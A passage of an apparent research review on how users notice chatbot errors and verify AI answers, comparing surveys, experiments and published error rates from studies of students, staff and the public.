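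In Deutsch and Oca's study, engineering students did much better at catching errors. Each of 38 students judged four GPT-5.1 solutions to physics problems, two right and two wrong. They accepted the wrong solutions only 7.9% of the time. But the problems were multiple-choice questions on basic concepts, so a student could work out the answer and check whether GPT-5.1 had chosen the same option. The students were also suspicious in general, and rejected the correct solutions 21.1% of the time.

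Rejections of correct answers belong in the model too:

answers thought false = Q × [e × d + (1 − e) × f]

Here Q is the number of questions, e the error rate, d the chance of noticing a false answer, and f the chance of mistaking a correct answer for a false one. If Deutsch and Oca's students saw 100 answers, 5 of them false, then at the rates above they would reject 4.6 of the false answers and 20 of the correct ones. About four in five of the answers they took for hallucinations would be correct.

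In everyday use f is surely lower, because nobody has just asked people to look for mistakes. Still, the calculation suggests that mistaken reports will make up a larger share of all reports as chatbots improve, because false answers become rarer while correct answers that people find hard to believe do not.

Deutsch and Oca also found that students who used AI more often judged the solutions less accurately (ρ = −0.36, p = .025). The estimate is rough because it comes from 38 students and four solutions. If the pattern holds more widely, heavy users encounter more errors but notice a smaller share of them, so they could report about as many as light users do.

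### How often chatbots err now

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates for prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search switched on. OpenAI used another language model with web access to look for factual errors in the answers. Human reviewers agreed with this model on 75% of claims, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the model had tended to catch genuine errors that the reviewers missed. Some doubt therefore remains about how many errors a chatbot has made, even when trained reviewers check its answers.

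The first two columns of figures below come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in the same document. The last two take the answers with a major error and apply the invented users' chances of noticing such an error, 0.58 and 0.18.

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Noticed per 100 answers, careful user | Noticed per 100 answers, casual user |
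|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 11.9 | 3.7 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 12.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 2.8 | 0.9 |

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o when Hannig and colleagues conducted their survey in spring 2025. A casual user of GPT-4o would notice more errors than a careful user of GPT-5's thinking model, so researchers who compare reported errors from different years could easily mistake the effect of a new model for a change in users.

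The figures also affect how to read the answer "I have never noticed an error". If 20.6% of answers contain a major error and errors fall at random, the chance that 20 answers contain none is about 1% (0.794²⁰). A regular user who gave that reply in early 2025 had almost certainly overlooked something. At an error rate of 4.8%, the chance is 37%, so someone who says the same of GPT-5's thinking model may be right. But errors cluster in certain tasks, and a person who only has emails reworded could have gone a long time without seeing one even in 2025.

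Error rates vary widely with the questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4o gave wrong answers 52% of the time without web access. When given questions as screenshots, GPT-5.1 got 76% right on Deutsch and Oca's mechanics set but only 57% on a similar set about electricity and magnetism.

Experienced hallucinations also depend on how often a model declines to answer. In a comparison of two small models on SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and GPT-5's small thinking model declined 52%. The two got nearly the same share right (24% and 22%), but o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and the newer model on 26%. People who switched from o4-mini to the newer model would see about a third as many errors.

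Error rates have kept falling since. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the GPT-5.6 Sol model that paying ChatGPT users received that month makes roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cuts them by over 60% on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts and by about 30% on two other sets. OpenAI chose all these prompts because models tend to fail on them, so the results can't be added to the table above. One set consists of conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, which means somebody had noticed the errors. Sol improved about as much on that set as on the others, so there is no sign that noticeable errors are disappearing faster than the rest.

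The latest models still make some very simple mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

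The test consists of questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception tasks, so these figures are not error rates for everyday factual questions. The spread between models is more relevant here. Consistency scores for twelve of them ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so two people who both say they use "AI" may encounter errors at very different rates.

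Surveys from 2024 and 2025 therefore describe people who often encountered false answers, and repeating their questions won't by itself show how people respond now that errors are rarer. The statement "I have noticed that ChatGPT makes up facts" has no time limit, so someone who agrees with it in late 2026 may be thinking of a reference that GPT-3.5 invented three years earlier. To learn how people experience today's chatbots, researchers would have to ask when the error happened and which model produced it, though many users won't know which model they were using.

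## What counts as cautious behaviour

A student who has caught ChatGPT inventing a reference might respond by looking up every reference, no longer asking for references, wording requests more carefully, ignoring anything that looks odd, or giving up on ChatGPT altogether. All of these are cautious behaviour, but only the first involves checking the references. Surveys often group them together, which makes it hard to say how cautious anyone is.

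### The kinds of precaution

People can save the time it takes to check answers by not using chatbots for tasks where accuracy matters. One respondent to a survey by Ryser and colleagues in the winter of 2024–25 used ChatGPT only to shorten or rearrange their own text, and kept only the parts they liked. This person rarely needs to look anything up, because they already know what the text should say.

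People reword prompts to get better answers, but a better answer isn't always more accurate. Taylor, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Classroom*, describe medical students in Leicester who told ChatGPT to answer "from a UK point of view", which could well prevent a mistake. Many also told it to "be brief" because they found its answers too long. Students who gave either instruction could truthfully say that they reword their prompts.

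Conversations with the chatbot Claude also show that users who refine more do not always check more. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) found that users built on earlier replies, instead of accepting the first one, in 85.7% of 9,830 conversations. The share is high partly because the sample included only conversations with several exchanges. When Claude produced something like a document or code, users refined the work 9.7 percentage points more often than in other conversations but checked facts 3.7 points less often. They may have checked outside the chat, for example by running the code, which the logs wouldn't record.

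Judging whether an answer is plausible takes very little effort, and some people use that judgement to decide whether to check the answer at all. One of Ryser's respondents verified answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear. Since hallucinations usually sound right, this person probably checked few of them.

Not using a chatbot is the most complete precaution, but people also avoid chatbots for other reasons. Five of the 192 people in Ryser's survey never used language models. Their reasons included mistrust, not knowing about the tools, and wanting to think for themselves. The researchers asked non-users nothing else, so the survey provides little information about the respondents who may be the most cautious.

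These precautions can substitute for one another. A student who never asks for references has none to look up, so they would score high on a question about limiting use and low on a question about checking. Another student who looks up everything does not need to limit what they ask for. A questionnaire that averages three such items can therefore have a low alpha, about 0.43 if the average correlation between them is 0.2. Hannig and colleagues' three-item caution scale could have this problem.

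Alpha can be low even when people answer carefully, because someone who takes one precaution may not take another. A household can sensibly have smoke alarms, for example, without a fire extinguisher or home insurance. Researchers can still add up the precautions each person takes, but two people with the same total may behave very differently, and the total's correlation with trust will depend on which precautions the questionnaire included.

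### How anatomy students say they verify

A survey of medical students in Jordan shows what a wide range of behaviour can pass for verification. For *Perceptions and attitudes of medical students toward AI in anatomy learning*, Hoja, Mistareehi and colleagues (2026) invited all 1,302 second- and third-year medical students at Jordan University of Science and Technology to take an online survey between December 2025 and March 2026. Of the 351 who responded (27.0%), the researchers analysed only the answers of the 300 who used AI to learn anatomy. Nearly all of these 300 (96.0%) used ChatGPT.

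The table lists how students verified what AI told them. They could choose more than one response. The last column shows which responses count as checking.

| Response | Share of students | Is it checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the AI to answer from reliable sources, such as textbooks | 41.7% | No |
| Compare with textbooks and atlases | 40.3% | Yes |
| Compare with other AI platforms or online resources | 30.3% | Depends on the source |
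| Discuss with classmates | 24.0% | Yes, unless they asked the same chatbot |
| Ask an instructor | 13.3% | Yes |
| Do not usually verify | 34.0% | No |

The most popular way of verifying answers is thus to word the prompt a certain way. How much this matters depends on how many students did nothing else. Hoja and colleagues don't report that number, but their percentages limit what it could be. If the students who don't usually verify chose no other response, at least 40.3% of the sample compared answers with a textbook or atlas and at most 66.0% used any outside source, so between 34.0% and 59.7% used none.

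Even students who don't usually verify may catch some errors. In the sample, 67.7% used lecture notes or study sheets alongside AI, and a student with both open may notice a contradiction without trying to check anything.

Of the 300 students, 67.7% mostly trusted AI's anatomical information and 13.0% trusted it completely. Another 16.7% trusted it somewhat, and only 2.7% rarely or never trusted it. Two-thirds of the students also remembered receiving incorrect information, although most of these said it happened rarely. A further 24.7% were unsure or couldn't recall, and 8.7% said it had never happened.

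Hoja and colleagues compared students by sex, year and grades, but did not test whether students who trusted AI verified less. There were 242 students who mostly or completely trusted AI, and 102 who didn't usually verify. Even if all 102 were among the trusting students, the other 140, nearly half the sample, trusted AI and still claimed to verify it in some way. Some of the 140 may only have asked for reliable sources.

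Nearly three-quarters of the invited students didn't respond, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Trust and verification were each measured with a single question. The respectable alphas in the paper (0.785 to 0.867) are for other parts of the questionnaire and come from a pilot with 20 students.

### Hard cases

Asking a chatbot for an answer "based on reliable sources" may help if it prompts the chatbot to search the web. But the chatbot might also give the answer it would have given anyway and attach references to it. A student who makes this request has not yet compared the answer with anything. The request becomes part of a check if the student then opens the sources and reads them.

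Seeing a citation without opening the source does not count as a check, because the source may not support the answer. One of Ryser's respondents said they didn't verify answers because they trusted that the information came from valid Google sources, so believing that an answer has a source can lead someone to skip checking it.

Citation rates are also a poor guide to which chatbot is more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared models that were all told to cite their sources. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate, 84.7%, but came third in accuracy with 93.7%. GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate, 97.8%, but came fifth in accuracy with 85.0%. This comparison between models doesn't show whether asking for sources improves any one model's answers.

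Asking a second chatbot counts as checking, since its answer is evidence from outside the first one. The evidence may be poor, because two chatbots can learn from the same texts and find the same misleading web pages. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested this with 199 people, who each answered six factual questions. For each question, they saw an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

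When the original chatbot was right, people who opened more AI sources, such as other chatbots or AI search summaries, were more likely to answer correctly (p = .019). When it was wrong, opening more AI sources had no clear benefit (p = .329). Consulting a second chatbot may therefore help people confirm a correct answer more than it helps them spot a false one.

Opening ordinary web pages made no clear difference in either case. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which search results mislead people, and used the most common misleading answer as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, one question was which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The correct answer was a tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito. Someone who searched carelessly could easily find support for the mosquito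 and get the answer wrong despite checking.

Asking "are you sure?" requests more output from the same chatbot, so it doesn't count as checking unless the new reply leads the user to outside evidence. In the experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were also more likely to send the chatbot a message, but less likely to open other pages. A caution scale that counted both going back to the chatbot and looking elsewhere might therefore combine two behaviours with opposite relations to trust. The messages could have been about anything, so this isn't direct evidence about "are you sure?".

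### How wording changes the result

Someone who checks eight answers in ten can truthfully say that they check, that they don't always check, and that they have relied on unchecked answers. In Ryser's survey, 38% of users said they always verify ChatGPT's output, 51% selectively, and 11% never. One could therefore report that 89% of users check or that 62% leave some answers unchecked.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a University of Melbourne study that the consultancy KPMG helped to fund. They asked employees who used AI how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work. Sixty-six percent gave an answer other than "never", including 24% who answered "rarely". This is the source of the best-known figure in this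 area, that 66% of employees rely on AI without checking it.

The survey also asked employees how often they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it. The shares below all come from these two questions and the version for students.

| Question | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How often do you verify accuracy? (employees) | All except "never" | 96% |
| | Most of the time or always | 56% |
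| How often have you relied on output without evaluating it? (employees) | All except "never" | 66% |
| | Sometimes, often or very often | 42% |
| How often have you relied on output without evaluating it? (students) | All except "never" | 76% |
| | Sometimes, often or very often | 49% |

At least 22% of employees must have said both that they usually verify AI output and that they have relied on it without evaluating it (56 + 66 − 100). Both answers can be true, because the first describes a habit and the second covers any lapse, however long ago. Someone who has used AI daily for two years has had far more chances to lapse than someone who tried it twice.

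"Evaluating" is also broader than verifying. An employee who reads an answer closely and finds it plausible has arguably evaluated it, even without looking anything up. The 66% may therefore leave out people who rely on plausibility alone. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that it is also too low because people don't like to admit to careless work.

Among students, 52% said they regularly engage critically with AI, for instance by verifying its output or considering its limitations, while 76% had relied on output without evaluating it. Many students probably do both.

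Careful and careless use of AI can both be more common in the same group. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to engage critically with AI most of the time or always (53% against 40%). They were also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), which includes using output without evaluating it and breaking company policy. The difference in complacent use remained after accounting for how often people used AI. Trained employees could therefore look reckless or careful depending on whether a survey asks only about lapses or only about good habits.

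### What people do when researchers watch

Self-reports depend on people's memory and honesty. Some of Ryser's respondents said they always verify ChatGPT's output and then admitted they accept its summaries uncritically. Perhaps they didn't think summaries needed verifying.

Taylor and colleagues avoided this problem by sitting in on classes. Between January and March 2024 they observed 45 second-year students at the University of Leicester in seven sessions of case-based learning, in which small groups work through questions about clinical cases. They took notes on 30 hours of group work, collected 114 screenshots of ChatGPT conversations and held focus groups. Most students who used ChatGPT used GPT-3.5.

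The students knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, but the researchers rarely saw them compare its answers with another source. One student had stopped checking because the answers had matched the lecture slides "pretty much every time". That was real evidence, but it came from questions the slides could answer. Students mostly turned to ChatGPT when they were stuck, often after failing to find the answer in the slides. ChatGPT may well be less reliable on such questions, and the student has nothing at hand to check its answers against.

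In one case, ChatGPT generated the false claim that protamine, a drug that counteracts the blood thinner heparin, binds reversibly. The students noticed the error only because the lecture had covered the correct mechanism.

Groups that worked well together did debate what ChatGPT told them, and a tutor reviewed every answer before the students could leave. Students who know that a doctor will review their workbook have less reason to open a textbook, so they might check more when studying alone. But they might also check less with no researcher in the room. Two of the three observers were the students' own tutors, whose presence should have encouraged good behaviour. The paper gives no count of checks, so "rarely" is the researchers' judgement.

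Yazan and colleagues did count, and found much more checking. Of their 199 participants, 82 (41%) opened non-AI pages for all six questions, 63 (32%) for none, and 54 (27%) for some. In Ryser's survey, 38% said they always checked, 11% never and 51% selectively. The shares who always checked are close, but far more people never checked in Yazan's study. The gap may not be due to dishonesty, because six similar trivia questions give people little reason to be selective, whereas Ryser's respondents were describing everything they use ChatGPT for.

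The experiment also made checking unusually easy, because every question page had a button that opened a Google search for that question. Participants knew that the extension was recording them and earned £0.10 for each correct answer, whereas the students in Leicester wanted to finish the workbook. Neither team asked people how often they check and then watched the same people, so neither could measure how much people overstate their checking.

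### Whether users open cited sources

Many chatbots now link to their sources, so researchers can count clicks. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from the mid-2025 versions of nine chatbots. Students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. Hovering can bring up a preview of the source, which gives students more information than the citation alone but less than the full source.

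The 12% click rate works out at roughly one click per answer, since ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average in the same paper's tests. One well-chosen click may be enough to verify a simple fact, so the rate may not be too low, even for people whose task was to judge accuracy. The rates are rough because only 12 students took part.

The largest set of click data concerns the AI summaries in Google's search results, which are not chatbots but also cite sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults. They made nearly 69,000 searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. That headline is slightly wrong, because the 1% is a share of visits, not users. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one, according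 to the finding quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, and the share of users who did so at least once may be much higher. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one. Some of the clicks in the 8% may have been made to check the summary.

Self-reported click rates are much higher. Press Gazette, citing the *Digital News Report 2026*, reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources; the share ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The Decoder reports 4%, but as a share of all respondents in 27 markets, most of whom presumably don't use chatbots for news. The two figures would be consistent if about one in ten respondents used chatbots for news.

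In an Ipsos study, one in four ChatGPT users in Britain said they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The study was part of work by a publishers' association on how AI affects its members, who lose money when people don't click.

Counting clicks on cited links can also miss most of the checking that people do. In Yazan's experiment, the chatbot always supplied links, and 68% of participants opened a non-AI page for at least one question. But the chatbot's links made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that people visited.

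## How checking varies with the task and the person

Most people who use chatbots check some answers and not others, depending on what they want the answer for, how much they already know and how much time they have.

### A survey of 1,000 American users

For a paper published in October 2026, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults from YouGov's online panel in May 2025. All of them used at least one of nine AI systems, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, once a month or more. The researchers excluded another 1,586 people who used the systems less often. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which makes one of the nine systems, and one of those four has since moved to OpenAI. Both companies have an interest in how reliable chatbots appear, although the results do not favor chatbots.

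Most respondents (81%) had received a false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days, and most of them said this happened rarely or sometimes. Nearly everyone (94.7%) checked answers some of the time, while 39 people never checked and 14 always did.

Fourteen in a thousand is far fewer than the 38% of Ryser's respondents who said they always verify. Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. Warren's team listed seven methods of checking and asked how often people used each one, from "never" to "always", rather than how often they checked overall. If a person had to answer "always" for all seven to be one of the 14, someone who looks up every answer but never discusses it with a friend would count as checking only sometimes. The 39 counted as never checking may also be too few, because a person who had only asked the chatbot how confident it is would count as having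 checked.

People most often checked answers by searching online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave and looking at what others had said about the topic online. They were least likely to ask for a confidence rating or compare several chatbots.

Respondents could give several reasons for double-checking. Most wanted accurate information for themselves (58.5%) or wanted to be sure of it before sharing it (52.2%). Some were testing how accurate AI is (39.8%) or said the subject was important or high-stakes (38.9%). "I don't trust AI very much" was also an option but was not among the three most common reasons. Many people evidently check because of how they plan to use an answer, whatever they think of the chatbot.

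On average, people were near neutral about the effort of fact-checking. On a five-point scale, the statement that fact-checking takes too much time averaged 2.92, and the statement "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false" averaged 3.12. Habits differed considerably between people, so the paper's conclusion that they neither agreed nor disagreed with the second statement is true only of the average. The standard deviation was 1.22, and it could not have exceeded about 1 if everyone had chosen 2, 3 or 4, so at least one person in six must have strongly agreed or strongly disagreed.

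### When a check is worth the effort

A simple calculation shows why the same person might check one answer and not the next. A check saves time on average if

p × d × L > t

where p is the chance that the answer is false, d the chance that the check would reveal this, L the time the error would cost if nobody caught it, and t the time the check takes.

Suppose a student thinks that one reference in ten is fake, that a catalogue search catches 90% of fakes, and that a fake would take an hour to fix later. The search saves 0.1 × 0.9 × 60 = 5.4 minutes on average and takes two minutes, so it is worth doing. A statistical argument in the same essay may be just as likely to be wrong. But if the student would find the flaw only 20% of the time, like the students in Dang and Nguyen's coursework, checking the argument saves only 0.1 × 0.2 × 60 = 1.2 minutes on average and takes 15, so the student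 checks only the reference.

People don't do this sum before deciding whether to check, but it shows how trust affects checking. Trust mainly changes p, not the other three terms. Two students who trust ChatGPT equally may therefore check very different amounts, for example because one has a deadline in an hour. The sum also suggests that people will check less as chatbots improve. If only one reference in fifty were fake, the same catalogue search would save about one minute on average, which is less than the two minutes it takes.

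People clearly care how serious an error would be. Warren's team asked respondents how important it would be to know when a chatbot is not confident in its answer, and 79% rated this as important for health and medical advice, 77% for legal matters, 72% for financial planning, 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-play, entertainment or games. The question did not measure checking, and someone may want a warning because they don't plan to look anything up. Still, the order is consistent with people checking more when more is at stake.

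Role-play probably comes last because little in it can be false, which is also true of a lot of ordinary use. *Still emerging* (Song, 2026) surveyed staff and students at one institution and found that students mainly used AI to improve their language and produce text. Students who only have their own writing polished can, like one of Ryser's respondents, be careful and still rarely look anything up. But an essay that the chatbot wrote from scratch may contain dozens of claims to check.

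Whether people check also depends on how much time they have. One of Warren's interviewees, a 23-year-old who used AI every week, said she would click on a source, but added, "let's say I'm in a rush. I probably would not want to".

Checking takes the most effort for people who feel they must check everything. *A Meta-synthesis of nursing students’ experiences with generative artificial intelligence-assisted learning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 qualitative studies with a total of 436 nursing students. In four of the studies, students described verification as a burden. One student in a Turkish focus group said they had to verify ChatGPT's information "all the time", whereas they accepted what a teacher told them as true. A postgraduate, also in Turkey, found ChatGPT helpful but felt awkward about never being sure its content was accurate.

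Nursing students have good reason to worry, since a false belief about a drug could one day harm a patient. But a review of interviews cannot show how common the feeling is, or whether the students who complain about checking do much of it. The remark about teachers compares how one student treats two sources. The student reports checking the one they trust less, as one would expect if trust reduces checking.

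### How students in Madrid verify answers

*Students' Trust in AI and Their Verification Strategies* (2025) covers 132 students at Camilo José Cela University in Madrid, 86 in engineering and technology and 46 in social sciences. They probably answered in 2025, since many named DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became widely known that January. ChatGPT was the main AI tool for 82.6% of them.

The researchers first asked students to describe in their own words how they verify AI's results. They waited until the next page to show specific habits for students to rate, so that students wouldn't tick methods they hardly used. The descriptions contained 212 mentions of a method or of having none.

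| What students said they do | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Search the internet | 35.4% |
| Use the same chatbot again or another AI tool | 25.9% |
| Compare with class exercises or assignments | 10.4% |
| Rely on their own knowledge | 9.9% |
| Compare with lessons or notes, or ask the teacher | 9.4% |
| Nothing | 4.3% |
| Search academic databases | 3.3% |
| Other | 1.4% |

The paper is too harsh in classing 76.9% of the mentions as insufficiently rigorous, and in places it describes this as 76.9% of participants. A student could mention several methods, so the figure is not a share of students. The paper also treats every internet search as inadequate unless the student named an academic source, though a quick search is a good way to check a date. It reaches 76.9% only by including the three answers in the "other" category. Searches, databases and class materials provide evidence from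 outside the chatbot's answer, and together they make up 58.5% of mentions. At most nine of the 132 students said they did nothing to check.

Students reported much more checking when the researchers suggested it. In a later question, 112 students (84.9%) said that they frequently or very frequently verify that a solution to an exercise matches the methods taught in class. The earlier open answers mentioned class materials only 42 times, so at most 42 students had thought of them unprompted. According to the paper, the open question covered every use of AI and the later one only exercises, which explains some of the gap. It is also easier to agree that you have a sensible habit than to think of it yourself.

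When AI offered a valid solution that differed from the one taught, 62.9% of students asked it to redo the problem the class way, and 31.1% studied the new solution. A solution can match the class method and still be wrong, so some of the checking against that method may serve mainly to make the work look right to a professor, who would notice a technique the course hadn't covered.

Most students (72.7%) said that professors rarely or never detected errors in the students' AI-assisted projects. The paper suggests that this may be why students verify so little. If errors usually go unpunished, L is small. Alternatively, the projects may have contained few errors, perhaps because students had already removed them.

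The more a student expected inadequate answers from Microsoft Copilot, the assistant that the university provides, the less often they tended to ask AI for its references and consult them (ρ = −0.21, p = .016). This goes against the idea that distrust leads to checking, but the correlation is weak, and 56.1% of the students did not use Copilot. The researchers also tested many pairs of questions, so a few such results would turn up by chance.

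Methods differed somewhat by field. Engineering students were about 16 percentage points more likely to compare answers with class exercises, while social science students were about 15 points more likely to use AI tools. This may be because engineering exercises, unlike essay questions, often have worked solutions. But there were only 46 social science students, so chance could account for much of the difference.

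### When users know little about the topic

People often ask a chatbot about things they don't understand, as the medical students in Leicester did when they were stuck. But the less someone knows about a topic, the less likely they are to notice a wrong answer.

Warren's June 2025 experiment with answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine shows how hard errors are to spot. Each participant looked at an answer for at least 30 seconds and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was correct. Some answers were badly wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day. Another gave the acceleration of a 2 kg block under a force of 4 newtons as 8 metres per second squared instead of 2. A third gave a starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, that was five times too high.

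Correct answers received an average rating of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. If one person rated a correct answer and another rated a wrong one, the correct answer would get the higher rating only about 55% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. In the survey a month earlier, 95.4% of a similar sample said they were at least somewhat confident in their ability to evaluate a chatbot's accuracy.

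People can still check claims about topics they don't know. A short search for the plant, the formula or the drug would probably have exposed each of these errors. But uninformed readers are less likely to suspect an error, and some people look things up only when they suspect one. These people are at most risk on unfamiliar topics. Someone who looks up every dose can catch a wrong one without knowing any pharmacology. Long arguments and derivations are harder to check, because there may be nothing simple to look up and a beginner may not be able to follow the correct version either.

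*The perceived impact of artificial intelligence on academic learning* (Dogaru, Pisică and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer evidence that people check more when they are familiar with a topic. The researchers surveyed 84 students at a technical university in Bucharest in March 2024. Students who had more structured exchanges with ChatGPT about topics they knew well, such as asking for precise instructions, scored higher on what the paper calls verification behaviour (r = 0.38). The researchers conclude that these students are more careful about checking ChatGPT's output.

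The verification score can't support that conclusion. About two-thirds of its weight comes from an item on asking ChatGPT to explain in detail when unsure, and the rest comes from an item on finding ChatGPT helpful for understanding concepts. Neither item involves evidence from outside ChatGPT, and the score's internal consistency is low (alpha = 0.577). The paper also uses the same score to measure learning gains and dependence on ChatGPT when testing a different hypothesis, so it treats a high score as a sign of both careful checking and dependence.

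Familiarity with the topic doesn't seem to make much difference either. Consulting ChatGPT about unfamiliar topics correlated with the score (r = 0.35) almost as strongly as discussing familiar ones did. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 0.18 to 0.55 for familiar topics and 0.15 to 0.53 for unfamiliar ones, overlap almost entirely. Perhaps students who talk to ChatGPT a lot do more of everything the questionnaire asked about. Those who consulted it on unfamiliar topics were also somewhat more likely to discuss familiar ones with it (r = 0.24), so people also use chatbots for subjects they know something about.

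When the Bucharest students doubted an answer, they turned to other sources about as often as they asked ChatGPT to justify it (p = .076 for the difference). They also noticed logical errors more often than incorrect information (p = .003). A reader who doesn't know the subject can still see that an argument is muddled, but can't easily tell a false fact from a true one.

Training might help people evaluate answers. *Integrating generative AI into physiotherapy education* (Schröder, Lindbäck and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 first-semester students at Linköping University in Sweden, who had not yet had AI training, with 80 third-semester students who had completed it. The trained students rated their ability to evaluate AI output at 5.5 out of 7, against 4.8 for the others. The difference was about twice as large for prompting ability (5.8 against 4.4).

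The two groups were different students, and the trained group had also spent a year longer at university. More importantly, the researchers measured how able students felt, not whether they could find an error, and confidence may differ greatly from ability. In Madrid, 60.6% of students believed they could often detect poor guidance from Copilot, which most of them did not use.

### Students and staff

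A lecturer who asks ChatGPT about their own subject can often spot an error immediately. They might look up less than a student does and still miss fewer mistakes, but they don't have this advantage in other subjects.

The best comparison of students and teachers comes from Wageningen University in the Netherlands. Noroozi, Taghizadeh Kerman and colleagues surveyed 764 students there in the 2024–25 academic year for *Mapping Students’ GenAI Literacy, Use, and Perceptions*. They asked 302 teachers much the same questions for *Mapping Teachers’ GenAI Literacy, Use, and Perception*. ChatGPT was the most common tool in both groups.

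| | Students | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Never use generative AI | 14% | 25% |
| Use it at least three times a week | 43% | 21% |
| Agree that they trust its information | 7% | 3% |
| Disagree that they trust its information | 54% | 62% |
| Agree that its answers need verifying against other sources | 83% | 75% |
| Answered "not applicable" to the question on verifying | 3% | 14% |

Among the students and teachers at Wageningen who gave an opinion, 91% of students and 95% of teachers agreed that answers need verifying. *‘Gen-AI hardly ever used for learning purposes’*, an article in Wageningen's own Resource, gives 83% for students and 75% for teachers, which makes students look more cautious. Those lower figures include people who gave no opinion. Far more teachers than students answered "not applicable", probably because more of them never use AI, and a few people in each group seem to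 have skipped the question.

The same adjustment widens the gap in trust. Of those who gave an opinion, 78% of teachers and 59% of students disagreed that they trust AI's information. Teachers were considerably more distrustful than students but only slightly more likely to say that answers need verifying. Nearly all the students said that answers need verifying, so this second gap could not have been much larger.

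A teacher may sincerely agree that answers need verifying and still never verify them. Survey answers about how much people use AI may also be unreliable. Noroozi told Resource that many students claimed to hardly ever use it for learning, which did not match what happened in Noroozi's own courses. According to WUR's *Mapping students and teachers perceptions of generative AI*, 942 students and 390 teachers took part, and the researchers analysed only complete responses. About a fifth of each group did not complete the survey, so the samples may not be representative.

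Cursor's *TU/e surveys on AI*, published in May 2026, reports that students and the 407 staff surveyed at Eindhoven University of Technology both appear to know too little about how AI works, including that it can hallucinate. Both groups also score relatively low on critically evaluating its output. Van Woensel, a professor who comments on the results, is more concerned about the students, who find output difficult to verify and may take hallucinations for facts.

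There is little other evidence on staff. DeStefano, Hackney and Moskal (2026) surveyed 3,164 people at the University of Central Florida for *Understanding the Generative AI Divide*. They remark that little research has examined how faculty and students at American universities use AI and what they know about it. In *'We need to move beyond a climate of suspicion'*, Cawley (November 2026) reported on a study that found major gaps between how students and lecturers see AI, but the two groups may still check it equally often.

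Song found that staff also varied so much in their use of AI and their expertise that many would have struggled to recognise which uses are educationally appropriate. An average for all staff would combine people who work with chatbots every day and people who have never opened one. There seem to be no staff data comparable to the browser records in Yazan's experiment or the classroom observations in Leicester, so nobody yet knows whether lecturers check more than their students do.

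## A German university survey that measured all three

Very few researchers have asked the same people how much they trust chatbots, what errors they have noticed and how cautious they are. Hannig and colleagues did so in spring 2025, starting on 3 March, when they surveyed 526 students and employees at a large German university. They published the results in April 2026 in the proceedings of CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. Participants who regularly used ChatGPT, the university's own chatbot or both rated whichever they used. Those who had noticed more errors trusted the chatbot less, but those who trusted it less were hardly any more cautious.

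### The 116 people who used both chatbots

Only people who used a chatbot at least once a month answered the main questions about it. Of the 526 respondents, 217 used only ChatGPT that often, 70 used only the university's chatbot, 116 used both and 123 used neither. Most of the paper's analysis, including all the correlations between trust, errors and caution, concerns the 116 who used both.

This group was mostly staff, with 52 researchers, 35 administrators and four professors. Only 22 (19%) were students, although students made up half of the whole sample. That is too few to analyse separately, since a correlation of −0.36 among 22 people would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.68 to 0.07.

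The researchers aimed for about 250 people who used both chatbots but got less than half that many. They recruited partly through the landing page of the university's chatbot and did not pay participants, which may have attracted people who liked that chatbot.

ChatGPT and the university's chatbot both ran on GPT-4o by default. The university gave its chatbot a logo and the university's colours, and set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. Unlike ChatGPT, the university's chatbot could not search the web or read uploaded documents. ChatGPT showed a permanent reminder under the prompt box that it can make mistakes, while the university's chatbot carried a warning only on its login page.

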